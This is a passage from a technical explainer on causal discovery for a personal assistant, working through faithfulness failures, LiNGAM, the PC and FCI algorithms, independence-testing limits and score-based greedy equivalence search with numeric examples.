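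An algorithm that tests for independence will therefore remove the arrow from reminders to completed tasks. It will also find that reminders and completed tasks are each related to annoyance, and that they are related to each other among days with equal annoyance. This pattern indicates a collider, so the algorithm will draw reminders → annoyance ← completed tasks. This reverses the arrow between annoyance and tasks, implying that completing tasks annoys the user. An assistant that trusted this graph would conclude that making reminders less annoying wouldn't help the user complete more tasks, when a reminder that caused no annoyance would actually add 0.30 tasks.

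Spirtes and Zhang note that faithfulness is partly testable, because if it holds, some DAG must match the independences in the data exactly. The reminder data would pass this test, since the wrong graph matches their independences exactly.

The usual defense of faithfulness is weaker for assistants because people tune them. The defense is that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the arrows are drawn from a continuous distribution. But if a developer keeps adding reminders for as long as each one increases the number of completed tasks, they will stop roughly where one more would lose as many tasks through annoyance as it would gain by reminding people.

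Near-cancellation is more common and almost as harmful. Suppose the direct effect is 0.33, so the total is 0.03. If reminders and the other influences on annoyance and tasks each have a variance of 1, the correlation between reminders and tasks is about 0.027. The assistant would need about 11,000 days of data, or thirty years, for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

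In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2013), Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues studied how often correlations come this close to zero in random graphs with linear effects and normally distributed noise. They chose the strength of each arrow uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The table gives their results for graphs with ten variables and about two neighbors per variable, along with the approximate number of records needed to detect each correlation by the standard above.

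| Size of correlation | Graphs with at least one this small where the true graph implies a relationship | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all | 800 |
| 0.01 | about 90% | 80,000 |
| 0.001 | about 70% | 8 million |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic. With ten variables, there are 11,520 ways to choose a pair and a set of others to hold fixed, and a graph counts if just one of the resulting correlations is small. The PC algorithm, a standard method based on independence tests, needs only some of these correlations. But when Uhler and colleagues looked only at correlations between directly joined variables, holding few others fixed, the share fell only slightly. Making all the arrows strong helped a lot in graphs where a single path joins any two variables, but hardly at all in graphs with many paths between the same variables, because strong effects can cancel too. *Estimating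 Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) reports that a later study confirmed these findings for neural networks and nonlinear effects.

Knowing the order of events removes much of the difficulty. If the assistant knows that reminders come before annoyance and annoyance before completed tasks, it can compare days with equal annoyance and will find the direct effect of 0.30. Uhler and colleagues likewise note that when the order of three variables is known, each arrow needs only an ordinary test of whether its strength is zero.

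### No sample size is always enough

Under the Markov condition and faithfulness, several discovery methods are pointwise consistent, which means that for any particular true graph and arrow strengths, the chance of an error goes to zero as the data grow. But the amount of data needed depends on the strengths, which nobody knows in advance. Uniform consistency is the stronger guarantee that some number of records keeps the chance of a serious error low, whatever the true graph and strengths are.

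Robins and colleagues proved in 2003 that when the time order is unknown, no method that ever commits to an answer can give this guarantee under those two assumptions. Zhang and Spirtes (2012) explain in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* that the proof uses pairs of almost identical distributions that imply different causal effects.

The reminders example provides such a pair. For any number of days, the total effect can be so close to zero that the data look just like data from the collider graph. But the effect of annoyance on completed tasks is −0.5 in the true graph and zero in the collider graph. A method that returns zero whenever the data show the collider pattern can therefore be badly wrong at any sample size.

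Zhang and Spirtes proved that a stronger assumption, called strong faithfulness, restores the guarantee even when there are hidden common causes. It requires every correlation that the graph does not force to zero to exceed some fixed minimum. But the minimum has to be large enough to detect with the data at hand, and the results of Uhler and colleagues suggest that the assumption is often false when the minimum is that large.

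Zhang and Spirtes also considered a weaker assumption, that a small correlation implies a small direct effect. This allows weak arrows, but the algorithm then returns "no conclusion" more often. Spirtes and Zhang later weakened the assumption further by applying it only to triangles, in which each of three variables is joined to the other two. Reminders, annoyance and tasks form a triangle that violates this version too. Spirtes and Zhang acknowledge that it is unclear whether the change makes the assumption much more likely to hold, or the estimates much more accurate in practice.

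### Orienting a single pair

A different approach uses information that independence tests ignore. Suppose that sleep problems cause low mood, and that each is measured relative to the user's average. Sleep problems are one point above or below average, and other influences independently shift low mood by one point either way. Low mood is the sum of these two values, and their four combinations are equally common.

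| Sleep problems | Other influences | Low mood | Error when predicting mood from sleep | Error when predicting sleep from mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |

Only predictions in the true direction, from sleep to mood, have errors that are independent of the score used to make them. The best straight-line prediction of mood is the sleep score itself, and its errors are the other influences on mood, which are independent of sleep. The best straight-line prediction of sleep is half the mood score. This is exactly right when mood is −2 or +2 but off by one point when mood is 0, so its errors depend on mood.

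This is the idea behind LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model. It assumes that effects are straight-line, that there are no loops or hidden common causes, and that the noise is not normally distributed (Gaussian). The last assumption is essential because if both sleep and the other influences were normally distributed, the errors would be independent in both directions and the data would again fit either arrow.

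Additive-noise methods allow curved effects, and when the effect is curved, they can work even with normal noise. Suppose mood is best after eight hours of sleep and worse after more or less, apart from some independent noise. Predicting mood from hours of sleep leaves errors of the same size however long the person slept. But the errors in predicting sleep from mood are larger when mood is bad, because a good mood suggests about eight hours while a bad mood could mean five or eleven. Again, the errors are independent of the predictor in only one direction.

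### Sleep problems and depression

*Pairwise Measures of Causal Direction in the Epidemiology of Sleep Problems* (Rosenström, Jokela and colleagues, 2012) applied LiNGAM to two surveys, one of about 1,700 Finns aged 30 to 45 and the other of 6,640 people in their early fifties from Wisconsin. It used three statistics. The most general, DirectLiNGAM, measures how strongly the prediction errors depend on the predictor in each direction. The other two rely on particular departures from the normal distribution, one on skewness and the other on kurtosis (how heavy the tails are).

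They first tried the statistics on a question with a known answer. For 1,348 of the Finns, they had the parents' social status in 1983 and the participant's own in 2007, based on education and income. A child's status in 2007 cannot have caused the parents' status in 1983. The researchers drew 2,000 new samples from the data at random, and each statistic indicated that the parents' status was the cause in at least 99.9% of them. This is reassuring, but the test covers only one pair of variables, and guessing would have a 50% chance of getting it right.

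The Finns had also answered two depression questionnaires, one about mild symptoms and one designed more for clinical use. The researchers removed the questions about sleep and tiredness from both. The table shows how often each statistic indicated that sleep problems were the cause, using scores that were all on a standard scale.

| | DirectLiNGAM | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, mild symptoms | 98.6% | 97.2% | 71.5% |
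| Finland, clinical questionnaire | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| Wisconsin | 100% | 0% | 0.15% |

In the Finnish data, the direction of the causal arrow reversed when the depression questionnaire changed, although scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.77. In the Wisconsin data, the statistics contradicted each other almost every time. Resampling shows how much a result depends on who happened to take part, but not whether the method's assumptions are true, so a result that appears in 100% of resamples may still be wrong.

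Rosenström and colleagues gave most weight to the questionnaire about mild symptoms, because its data came closest to meeting the assumptions. They predicted that sleep problems cause mild depression more than the reverse, and drew no conclusion about severe depression. The prediction is plausible, and they note that other studies have found that sleep problems often come first. But they think the two probably affect each other, which LiNGAM cannot represent. Each person also supplied only one set of answers, so even a correct result would not establish the direction for an individual user.

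In simulations based on the researchers' data, DirectLiNGAM tolerated considerable measurement error and a small amount of hidden confounding. It picked the right direction 99.9% of the time even when they reduced both variables to two categories. But a two-by-two table fits either causal direction, so this accuracy must have come from the distributions they assumed.

### How a floor can reverse the arrow

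On the clinical questionnaire, 22.8% of the Finns got the lowest possible score, compared with 1.5% on the one about mild symptoms. Such a floor can be enough to reverse the inferred arrow. In the example where sleep problems cause low mood, a questionnaire that detects only worse-than-average moods would record −2 as 0.

| Sleep problems | Recorded low mood | Error when predicting mood from sleep | Error when predicting sleep from mood |
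|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −2/3 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −2/3 |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | +4/3 |
| +1 | 2 | +1 | 0 |

The errors now depend on the predictor in both directions, so neither arrow fits the model. An algorithm that must pick one will take the direction with the weaker dependence, measured by mutual information, which is zero when two things are independent. Before the floor, it was 0 bits for the true direction and 1 bit for the reverse. With the floor, it is 1 bit for the true direction and 0.81 bits for the reverse, so the algorithm picks the reverse, in which low mood causes sleep problems.

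A ceiling has the same effect on a well-being scale where every contented user gives the top rating. An analyst can look for the problem by counting the answers at either end of the scale and by checking whether the errors are independent of the predictor in the chosen direction. In the Finnish data, the independence check clearly failed for the clinical questionnaire. Measuring the same mood with a second, more sensitive scale is a further safeguard, and doing so revealed the reversal in Finland.

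### Using the order of the answers

Ni and colleagues use a model for ordered answers such as "never", "sometimes" and "often". It assumes that each answer about the cause shifts the answers about the effect up or down a scale with fixed cut points. Here is an invented example with 300 people, in which trouble sleeping causes low mood.

| Trouble sleeping | Low mood: never | Sometimes | Often |
|---|---|---|---|
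| Never | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Sometimes | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Often | 10 | 40 | 50 |

In the logistic version of the model, a shift multiplies the odds at every cut point by the same factor. When trouble sleeping goes from "never" to "sometimes", the odds of at least some low mood rise from 1 to 3 and the odds of frequent low mood rise from 1/9 to 1/3, so both triple. When low mood goes from "never" to "sometimes", the odds of at least some trouble sleeping rise by a factor of 3.21 and the odds of frequent trouble by a factor of 3.33. These factors would be equal if low mood were the cause, so the model fits only in the true direction, from trouble sleeping to low mood.

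The difference between 3.21 and 3.33 is so small, though, that detecting it reliably would take more than 100,000 people. Other tables can have larger differences. But when each question has only two possible answers, there is a single cut point and the model fits any table in both directions, so this method cannot determine the direction of the late-chat arrow either.

Ni and colleagues tested the method on simulated answers to ten five-point questions. Independence tests could never orient four of the arrows in the true graph, whereas the ordinal method recovered the whole graph when it had enough data. But the simulated answers came from the kind of model the method assumes, so the result does not show how well it works on real answers.

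Ni and colleagues then analyzed a survey of 24 symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression. Their method drew an arrow from distress caused by obsessions to sadness, and another from sadness to suicidal thoughts. The second arrow appeared in 91% of resamples. Both seem plausible, and the first agrees with studies in which obsessive-compulsive symptoms often come before depression. But nobody knows the true graph, and the method assumes no loops and no hidden common causes. They regard the method as a way to generate hypotheses that clinical interventions would have to confirm.

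The method also treats the recorded answers as causes and effects. Ni and colleagues contrast it with copula methods, which put the arrows between continuous states underlying the answers and can recover only the Markov equivalence class. The underlying states are a more natural choice for a person, because choosing "often" on a question about distress does not cause sadness. If those states are normally distributed and affect each other linearly, the answers to two such questions contain no information about direction, and any arrow the ordinal method draws between them comes from its assumptions or from chance.

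## Building the graph from independence tests

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is the standard way to build a causal graph from independence tests. If every test result is correct and the four assumptions hold, it returns the correct CPDAG. But with a few months of data on one person, some results will be wrong, and one wrong result can reverse several arrows.

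### The steps of PC

Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, set out the algorithm in detail:

1. Join every pair of variables with a line.
2. Test whether each pair is independent. If it is, delete the line and record that nothing had to be held fixed (an empty separating set).
3. Test the pairs that are still joined while holding one other variable fixed, then two, and so on, choosing these variables only from the current neighbors of one member of the pair. If a pair becomes independent, delete its line and record which variables were held fixed. Stop when no variable has enough neighbors left.
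4. Find every case of A — B — C in which no line joins A and C. If B is not in the separating set of A and C, draw a collider, A → B ← C.
5. Direct as many of the remaining lines as possible with the propagation rules below.

Step 3 can ignore most combinations of variables. If no arrow joins two variables, holding the direct causes of one of them fixed will make the two independent, and a variable's direct causes are always among its neighbors. This makes PC fast enough for thousands of variables if each has few neighbors.

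Step 4 works because the separating set must include B if B is the middle of a chain or fork, and must exclude B if B is a collider.

The propagation rules direct a line when the opposite direction would create a loop or a collider that step 4 did not find:

- If A → B — C and no line joins A and C, draw B → C. The opposite arrow would make B a collider.
- If A → B → C and a line joins A and C, draw A → C. The opposite arrow would complete a loop.
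- If A — C → B and A — D → B, no line joins C and D, and a line joins A and B, draw A → B. With B → A, avoiding loops would require both C → A and D → A, which would make A a collider.

### How a missed dependence reverses an arrow

Suppose street noise causes trouble sleeping, which causes late chatting. All three vary on continuous scales, with normally distributed error terms. An increase of one standard deviation in street noise raises trouble sleeping by 0.3 standard deviations, and an increase of one standard deviation in trouble sleeping raises late chatting by 0.4 standard deviations. The correlation between street noise and late chatting is then 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

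To test whether a correlation r is zero, PC can compute ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) and multiply it by the square root of the number of nights minus three. At the usual 5% level, it treats the variables as dependent if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 200 nights, a correlation of 0.12 gives 0.1206 × 14.04 = 1.69, so PC treats the variables as independent.

| Pair | True correlation | Expected statistic, 200 nights | Expected statistic, 1,000 nights |
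|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and trouble sleeping | 0.30 | 4.3 | 9.8 |
| Trouble sleeping and late chat | 0.40 | 5.9 | 13.4 |
| Noise and late chat | 0.12 | 1.69 | 3.8 |

Because the test statistic is 1.69, PC deletes the line between noise and late chat in step 2 and records an empty separating set. The other two lines remain after every test, so noise and late chat are each linked to trouble sleeping but not to each other. Since trouble sleeping is not in the separating set, PC draws noise → trouble sleeping ← late chat in step 4. The graph now implies that late chats cause trouble sleeping, when trouble sleeping is actually the cause.

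The statistic has a standard deviation of about 1 across samples. PC makes this mistake in about 60% of samples of 200 nights and about 3% of samples of 1,000 nights.

If PC detects the correlation, it will usually delete the line in step 3, after holding trouble sleeping fixed. It then returns noise — trouble sleeping — late chat with no arrowheads, which is the correct CPDAG. Somebody who knows that a user's sleep does not affect traffic can add noise → trouble sleeping, and the first propagation rule then gives trouble sleeping → late chat. If PC misses the correlation, its mistaken output has two definite arrows, because it treats the failure to detect a dependence as proof of independence and then uses that supposed independence as evidence about direction.

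The problem is worst with a moderate amount of data. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the correlation of 0.3 between noise and trouble sleeping takes about 85 nights of data, and the correlation of 0.12 that decides the direction takes about 540. With a number of nights between these two, PC often has enough data to draw the lines but not to direct them.

PC may also draw false colliders more often than it misses real ones. *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) shows this for a simple model in which every test has the same low error rates and errors are independent across tests. Real tests share data, so their errors are not independent, but the result might still hold more widely because PC tries the smallest separating sets first. If it stops too early, it has probably left out the middle variable.

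### Checking a collider before drawing it

One safeguard, a variant called conservative PC, looks for every separating set of A and C among their neighbors before drawing a collider at B. It draws the collider only if B is in none of them, and leaves the triple undecided if B is in some but not others.

In the street-noise example, noise and late chat seem independent both with nothing held fixed and with trouble sleeping held fixed. Trouble sleeping is therefore in only one of the two separating sets, so the conservative version draws no arrows. This check would prevent the mistake in about 19 of every 20 samples where ordinary PC makes it.

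The conservative version also rejects many real colliders. If late chats did cause trouble sleeping, with the same strengths of 0.4 and 0.3, then holding trouble sleeping fixed would create a correlation of only −0.14 between noise and late chats. With 200 nights of data, the test would miss that correlation about half the time, and the conservative version would again draw no arrows. That is reasonable, since 200 nights of data are often too few to distinguish the two graphs.

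Colombo and Maathuis found that the conservative version left most triples undecided, so they proposed a majority rule, which draws the collider if B is in fewer than half of the separating sets. An exact tie leaves the triple undecided, so this rule would also guard against error in the street-noise example. They note that both versions may direct far fewer lines than ordinary PC, but that their arrows deserve more trust.

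### Choosing the threshold

A stricter test makes the street-noise mistake more likely. The table shows how often the test misses the correlation between noise and late chat at different significance levels.

| Significance level | Missed with 200 nights | Missed with 1,000 nights | Chance that a test finds a dependence that does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 11% | 1% |
| 5% | 61% | 3% | 5% |
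| 20% | 34% | 0.6% | 20% |

With a looser threshold, PC keeps more false lines. A false line between noise and late chat would join all three variables in a triangle, which contains no unshielded triple, so PC would draw no arrows. This error does less harm here, but in a larger graph, false lines can hide real colliders and help create false colliders.

Zhu and colleagues describe simulations in which PC's arrows became less accurate when the sample grew to 400. The researchers who ran them suspected that larger samples had produced more false lines, and recommended stricter thresholds as the sample grows. This fits the table, where a 1% threshold does much less damage with 1,000 nights than with 200. An analyst with a short record can run PC at several thresholds and distrust any arrow that changes direction.

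In *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) list correct test results as a fourth assumption, alongside the Markov condition, faithfulness and the absence of hidden common causes. They consider it the most fragile assumption in practice, but also the one analysts control most, because they choose the test, the threshold and the sample size. An assistant has less control over the sample size, since one user supplies only one night of data per day.

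### How one error spreads

Suppose deadlines increase a user's workload, workload increases stress, and stress leads to both late chats and snacking. This graph has no colliders, so the correct CPDAG has no arrowheads:

deadlines — workload — stress — late chat, with another line from stress to snacking

Now suppose that PC misses the weak correlation between late chats and snacking but gets every other test right. It goes wrong as follows:

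1. It deletes the line between late chats and snacking with an empty separating set, so it draws late chat → stress ← snacking.
2. Late chat → stress — workload now matches the first propagation rule, so it draws stress → workload.
3. Stress → workload — deadlines matches the same rule, so it draws workload → deadlines.

One missed correlation has reversed all four arrows. Someone would probably notice the error in this graph, because snacking does not cause deadlines, but it might be much harder to spot in a graph made up entirely of moods and symptoms.

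Errors can also spread while PC is still deleting lines. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) explains that early results determine which tests an algorithm runs later and how it interprets them. In one of its examples, an expert wrongly rules out part of the graph in advance. PC then ends up with false lines between all three pairs of the remaining variables, even with perfect tests and unlimited data.

In *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach*, Huang and Zhou (2025) measured how far an error spreads in their own procedure. The procedure starts from a graph learned with PC and directs the remaining lines one at a time. For each line, it compares how well additive-noise models fit in the two directions, draws an arrow if the difference is large enough, and applies the propagation rules.

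They recorded the first wrong arrow that this procedure drew, then ran the rest of it twice, once with the error and once with the arrow corrected. They repeated this on 300 simulated datasets in each of eight settings, using networks of 24 and 44 variables. Correcting the arrow increased the number of right arrows by an average of 1.3 to 1.6 in six settings and by about 3.5 and 3.7 in the other two, including the corrected arrow itself. The number of wrong arrows changed by less than one in every setting, so most of the additional harm came from lines that stayed undirected.

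Huang and Zhou conclude that the downstream effect is minimal because the procedure begins with pairs that have no common neighbors. If it reverses an arrow between such a pair, the propagation rules often have nothing to act on.

This is encouraging for their procedure, but it is weak evidence about the deadlines example, because they tracked errors only from the model comparison onward, after PC had already drawn its colliders. A false collider puts two arrowheads on the same variable, and the first propagation rule works from such arrowheads. In a separate experiment, they started from more and less accurate PC graphs, and the gap in accuracy stayed about the same to the end. Their later steps therefore neither amplified PC's errors nor made up for a less accurate starting graph.

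### When the order of the columns matters

PC can give different graphs for the same data if the columns are in a different order. Colombo and Maathuis give an example with five variables, here labeled A to E. B and D are independent when A and C are held fixed, and one test wrongly finds C and D independent.

- If PC tests B and D first, it correctly deletes their line. It then wrongly deletes the line between C and D, so the graph has one error.
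- If PC tests C and D first, it wrongly deletes their line, and C is no longer a neighbor of D. PC therefore never tests B and D with A and C held fixed, so it keeps their line. The graph has two errors.

They also ran PC 25 times on the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast samples, each time with the genes in a random order. Each run returned about 5,000 lines. Around 1,500 lines appeared in every run, but about 2,000 appeared in half the runs or fewer. When the researchers used the graphs to predict the effects of switching off genes, graphs from some orders did much better than guessing and graphs from others did no better.

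Their remedy, PC-stable, fixes each variable's list of neighbors at the start of each round of tests and updates it only after the round ends, so the lines no longer depend on the order of the columns. *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016) notes that PC-stable needs more tests and takes longer. The extra time should rarely matter for an assistant with a few dozen variables, though order dependence is usually minor at that size too. PC-stable would not prevent the street-noise mistake, which occurs with any column order.

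Order can still affect the arrows. Suppose the tests imply both A → B ← C and B → C ← D. These colliders require opposite arrows between B and C, and the software that Colombo and Maathuis examined kept whichever arrow it drew last. They propose drawing B ↔ C to mark the conflict. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) describes an algorithm that reports groups of triples that no DAG with those lines can fit, because their labels contradict each other or force a loop. Such a conflict means that something is wrong, but a graph can also be wrong without containing any contradictions, as the street-noise and deadlines graphs are.

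### What FCI adds

FCI allows for hidden common causes. It starts with PC's tests and then runs more, because when some causes are unmeasured, the variables that separate a pair may not be neighbors of either one. It returns a PAG instead of a CPDAG.

If unrecorded stress causes both late chats and trouble sleeping, PC will join them with a plain line, implying that one causes the other. FCI puts a circle at each end of the line, which also allows for a hidden cause. With more variables, FCI can sometimes establish that a hidden cause exists. Suppose noise affects only trouble sleeping, and having the next day off affects only late chats. Noise will then be unrelated to late chats, and days off to trouble sleeping. PC finds two conflicting colliders, but FCI draws trouble sleeping ↔ late chat, which indicates a hidden common cause. In Colombo and Maathuis's modified PC, ↔ means only that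 the results conflict, so a reader has to know which algorithm drew the graph.

FCI's drawbacks are that it determines the direction of fewer lines and needs more tests, each of which can give a wrong result. Zhu and colleagues recommend it for psychology, where unmeasured common causes are hard to avoid, but they note that few studies have examined how much data it needs.

FCI does not prevent the street-noise mistake either. If the test fails to detect the correlation of 0.12, FCI draws late chat ∘→ trouble sleeping, and the arrowhead wrongly rules out trouble sleeping as a cause of late chats.

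### Why no test suits all data

The street-noise test fails because there is too little data, but another problem remains with any amount of data. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves a limit on tests where the variable held fixed is continuous. If such a test wrongly reports a dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the true distribution, then it also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time.

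Suppose an assistant measures stress so precisely that no two days have the same value. To test whether late chats and trouble sleeping are independent given stress, it has to compare days with similar stress. But late chats and trouble sleeping might both depend on tiny differences in stress, in a pattern too fine for the data to reveal. They would then seem related on those days, even though the exact stress level fully explained the relationship. A test that avoids this error for every such pattern can never confidently report a dependence.

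The theorem does not apply if the variable held fixed has only a few values. With a yes-or-no record of stress, the assistant can test the stressful days and the calm days separately. But the groups shrink quickly as it holds more variables fixed. Five yes-or-no variables divide 200 nights into 32 groups of about six nights each.

For continuous variables, an analyst has to assume something about the data, such as that small changes in stress have small effects. Shah and Peters propose a test that makes this assumption easier to judge:

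1. Predict late chats from stress, and trouble sleeping from stress, using any suitable regression method.
2. Multiply the two prediction errors for each night.
3. Check whether the average product is further from zero than chance would explain.

The main requirement is that, as data accumulate, the product of the two predictions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than one divided by the number of nights. The test can still miss a dependence that averages out. If late chats went with better sleep on stressful days and equally worse sleep on calm ones, the products of the two predictions' errors could average zero.

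Testing whether the prediction errors are fully independent would catch more dependences but can also produce false positives. Shah and Peters give an example in which the variable being held fixed changes only the spread of the other two. If stress made both chat length and sleep more variable, large errors in predicting the two would tend to occur on the same days. A test for full independence would then falsely indicate a link between them.

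### Bullying among boys and girls

Because PC leaves many lines undirected, researchers who want a complete set of arrows may choose another method. Zhu and colleagues explain PC and FCI in their tutorial but use LiNGAM for its main example, a study of school bullying. They chose LiNGAM because most of the variables were not normally distributed and it returns a single DAG.

The data came from a 2005–2006 health survey of 9,227 students. The researchers filled in missing answers, combined the questions into 35 variables about family, friends, school, risky behavior, bullying and health, and fitted separate graphs for boys and girls.

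In both graphs, getting into fights and carrying weapons lead to being physically bullied. The boys' graph also had an arrow from number of friends to being physically bullied, and the girls' graph had one from delinquent friends. The label "delinquent friends" is uncertain because the text uses it for variable 23, which the key to the charts lists as attitude toward school.

Turning one graph into the other would require adding, deleting or reversing 143 arrows. The structural intervention distance, which counts the cases where one graph implies the wrong effect for an intervention if the other is true, was 906 out of a possible 1,190 for 35 variables.

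Zhu and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the labels "boy" and "girl" and fitted new graphs to see whether these differences reflected gender. The shuffled groups' graphs differed by at least 143 arrows in 13.6% of cases and had an intervention distance of at least 906 in 46.7%. Neither difference between the boys' and girls' graphs was statistically significant, and the researchers say the differences need replication.

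The second percentage is also a reason to doubt the graphs themselves. When the researchers divided the students at random, the two graphs differed on the effects of interventions about as much as the boys' and girls' graphs did. Even with thousands of students, the method did not give stable answers about what an intervention would do.

The researchers nevertheless suggest that risky behavior is more likely to be a cause of being bullied than a result. Psychologists disagree about this, and some argue that bullied teenagers take risks to cope. Each could cause the other, but LiNGAM cannot represent such a loop. Each student answered only once, so the data don't show which came first. If most students reported no bullying, their answers would cluster at the bottom of the scale, which can reverse LiNGAM's arrows. Zhu and colleagues describe the graph as a source of hypotheses, and an assistant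 advising a bullied teenager should not treat the arrows as established causes.

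## Building the graph by score and local search

PC tests each line separately, and when a test misses a weak correlation, PC discards the evidence that correlation provided. Score-based methods score each whole graph by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity, and search for the graph with the highest score. This makes better use of weak evidence, but the search can stop before it finds the highest-scoring graph, and even that graph can be wrong.

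### The BIC score

The usual score is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = log L − (k/2) × log n

Here n is the number of records, k is the number of strengths to estimate, usually one per arrow, and L is the probability of the data at the best-fitting strengths. With natural logarithms, an extra arrow is worth adding only if it raises log L by more than 2.65 with 200 nights of data, or 3.45 with 1,000.

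If effects are linear and the noise is normally distributed, log L depends on how much of each variable's variance its direct causes leave unexplained. In the street-noise example, street noise leaves 91% of the variance in trouble sleeping unexplained, and trouble sleeping leaves 84% of the variance in late chatting unexplained. With 200 nights, the true chain raises log L by −100 × (ln 0.91 + ln 0.84) = 26.87 compared with a graph with no arrows. The penalty for its two arrows is 5.30, so it scores 21.57. The table gives the scores when the correlations in the data exactly match the true ones.

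| Graph | 200 nights | 1,000 nights |
|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 0 | 0 |
| Trouble sleeping → late chat only | 14.79 | 83.72 |
| Noise → trouble sleeping → late chat (true) | 21.57 | 127.42 |
| Noise → trouble sleeping ← late chat (false collider) | 20.12 | 120.17 |
| All three pairs joined | 18.92 | 123.97 |

The true chain scores 1.45 log units higher than the false collider with 200 nights of data and 7.25 higher with 1,000. If the two graphs seemed equally likely beforehand, these gaps correspond to odds of about 4 to 1 and 1,400 to 1 in favor of the chain.

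In real samples the correlations vary, and the false collider outscores the chain in about 19% of samples of 200 nights and 2% of samples of 1,000. PC made the same mistake in about 60% and 3% of them, respectively. The score does better on short records because it only compares how well each graph explains the data. But a program that prints only the winning graph doesn't show that the odds were only 4 to 1, so an analyst should also look at the gap to the runner-up.

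BIC also gives the same score to every graph in a Markov equivalence class, a property called score equivalence. The reversed chain, late chat → trouble sleeping → noise, leaves the same 84% and 91% unexplained, so it also scores 21.57.

### Greedy equivalence search

Five variables allow 29,281 DAGs, which a laptop can score one by one. Six allow 3,781,503, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Scoring all the ten-variable DAGs at a million per second would take more than 100,000 years. Finding the best graph is also NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every dataset, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

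Most programs therefore improve a graph one step at a time. The standard method is greedy equivalence search, or GES:

1. Start with no lines.
2. **Insert:** try every way of adding one arrow, make the addition that raises the score most, and repeat until no addition raises it.
3. **Delete:** do the same with removals.
4. **Reverse (optional):** do the same with reversals.

GES moves between equivalence classes rather than single graphs. Before adding an arrow, it can pick any DAG in the current class, so there may be several ways to join the same two variables. With 200 nights of street-noise data, GES first joins trouble sleeping and late chat, which gains 14.79. It can then add noise → trouble sleeping to either DAG in that class. Adding it to trouble sleeping → late chat produces the chain and gains 6.78, while adding it to late chat → trouble sleeping produces the collider and gains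 only 5.33, so GES chooses the chain. Joining noise to late chat would then lower the score by 2.65, so GES stops at the correct CPDAG.

With enough data, GES is certain to find the right class if the score is locally consistent, meaning that adding an arrow from A to B raises the score when A still carries information about B given B's current causes, and lowers it otherwise. The insert phase then continues until the graph implies no false independences, and the delete phase removes unnecessary arrows. BIC is locally consistent for linear models with normal noise and for categorical data. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) notes that BDeu, a common Bayesian score for categorical data, differs from BIC only by a bounded amount as the sample grows.

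The guarantee also assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness and no hidden common causes. When two variables share a hidden common cause, ordinary GES, like PC, can draw an arrow between them even if neither causes the other. *Score-based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Linear Causal Models* extends greedy search to some linear models with hidden variables.

### Where the search gets stuck

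With limited data, GES can reach a local optimum, a graph that no single permitted change improves even though a better one exists. Nazaret and Blei (2024), in *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, tested how often this causes its errors. They simulated random graphs of 10 to 100 variables, with an average of two to four direct causes per variable. Effects were linear, the noise was normal, and each dataset had 10,000 records. Because they knew the true graph, they could compare its score on the same data with the score of the graph GES returned.

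Across 90 datasets, the true graph consistently scored higher than the one GES returned, which means the search had failed to find a better-scoring graph. If the returned graph had scored higher, the fault would have been in the score, since even a perfect search would have missed the true graph. GES also drew too many lines, especially when the true graph was dense. When variables had only one direct cause on average, it did about as well as the improved methods.

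Nazaret and Blei suspect that surplus arrows from the insert phase trap the search before the delete phase can remove them. A deletion can raise the score by at most the penalty it saves, which was 9.2 log units in their set-up because they doubled the usual BIC penalty. An insertion can raise the score far more, so a search that always takes the largest gain will leave deletions until late, even if it is allowed to delete at any time. An older variant of GES worked this way and did no better than the original.

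The XGES method makes any deletion that raises the score before it considers reversals, and any reversal that raises the score before it considers insertions. When no change raises the score, it removes one line anyway, forbids the search to put that line back, and continues. It keeps the new graph only if the final score is higher. XGES found graphs with higher scores and fewer errors than GES, and was up to ten times faster. It also recovered a larger share of the true lines, even though it deletes more readily.

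More data did not reliably make GES more accurate. With 50 variables and three direct causes each, it got worse beyond 10,000 records, probably because the penalty for an extra arrow becomes small relative to the fit. A heavier penalty helped up to a point, but GES did not match XGES at any setting. A user who supplies one record a day would take 27 years to reach 10,000, so this problem is more likely to affect a company that pools data from many users.

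The simulated data came from exactly the kind of model that BIC assumes, so these simulations isolate the performance of the search. Graphs with higher scores also had fewer errors. That might not hold for data on moods and habits, where effects may be nonlinear and common causes may be hidden.

### A less greedy step

Ejaz and Bareinboim (2025), in *Less Greedy Equivalence Search*, show how a single insertion can lead GES astray. Their example has four variables, X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>, Y and Z. No arrow joins X<sub>1</sub> and Y in the true graph, and the two are independent given Z, as noise and late chat are given trouble sleeping. Suppose GES has already joined Y and Z. It then has three options involving X<sub>1</sub>:

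- Add X<sub>1</sub> → Z, which is a true line. This raises the score.
- Add X<sub>1</sub> → Y to the version with Z → Y. This lowers the score, because Z already accounts for the relationship.
- Add X<sub>1</sub> → Y to the version with Y → Z. This raises the score, because nothing in that version accounts for the relationship yet.

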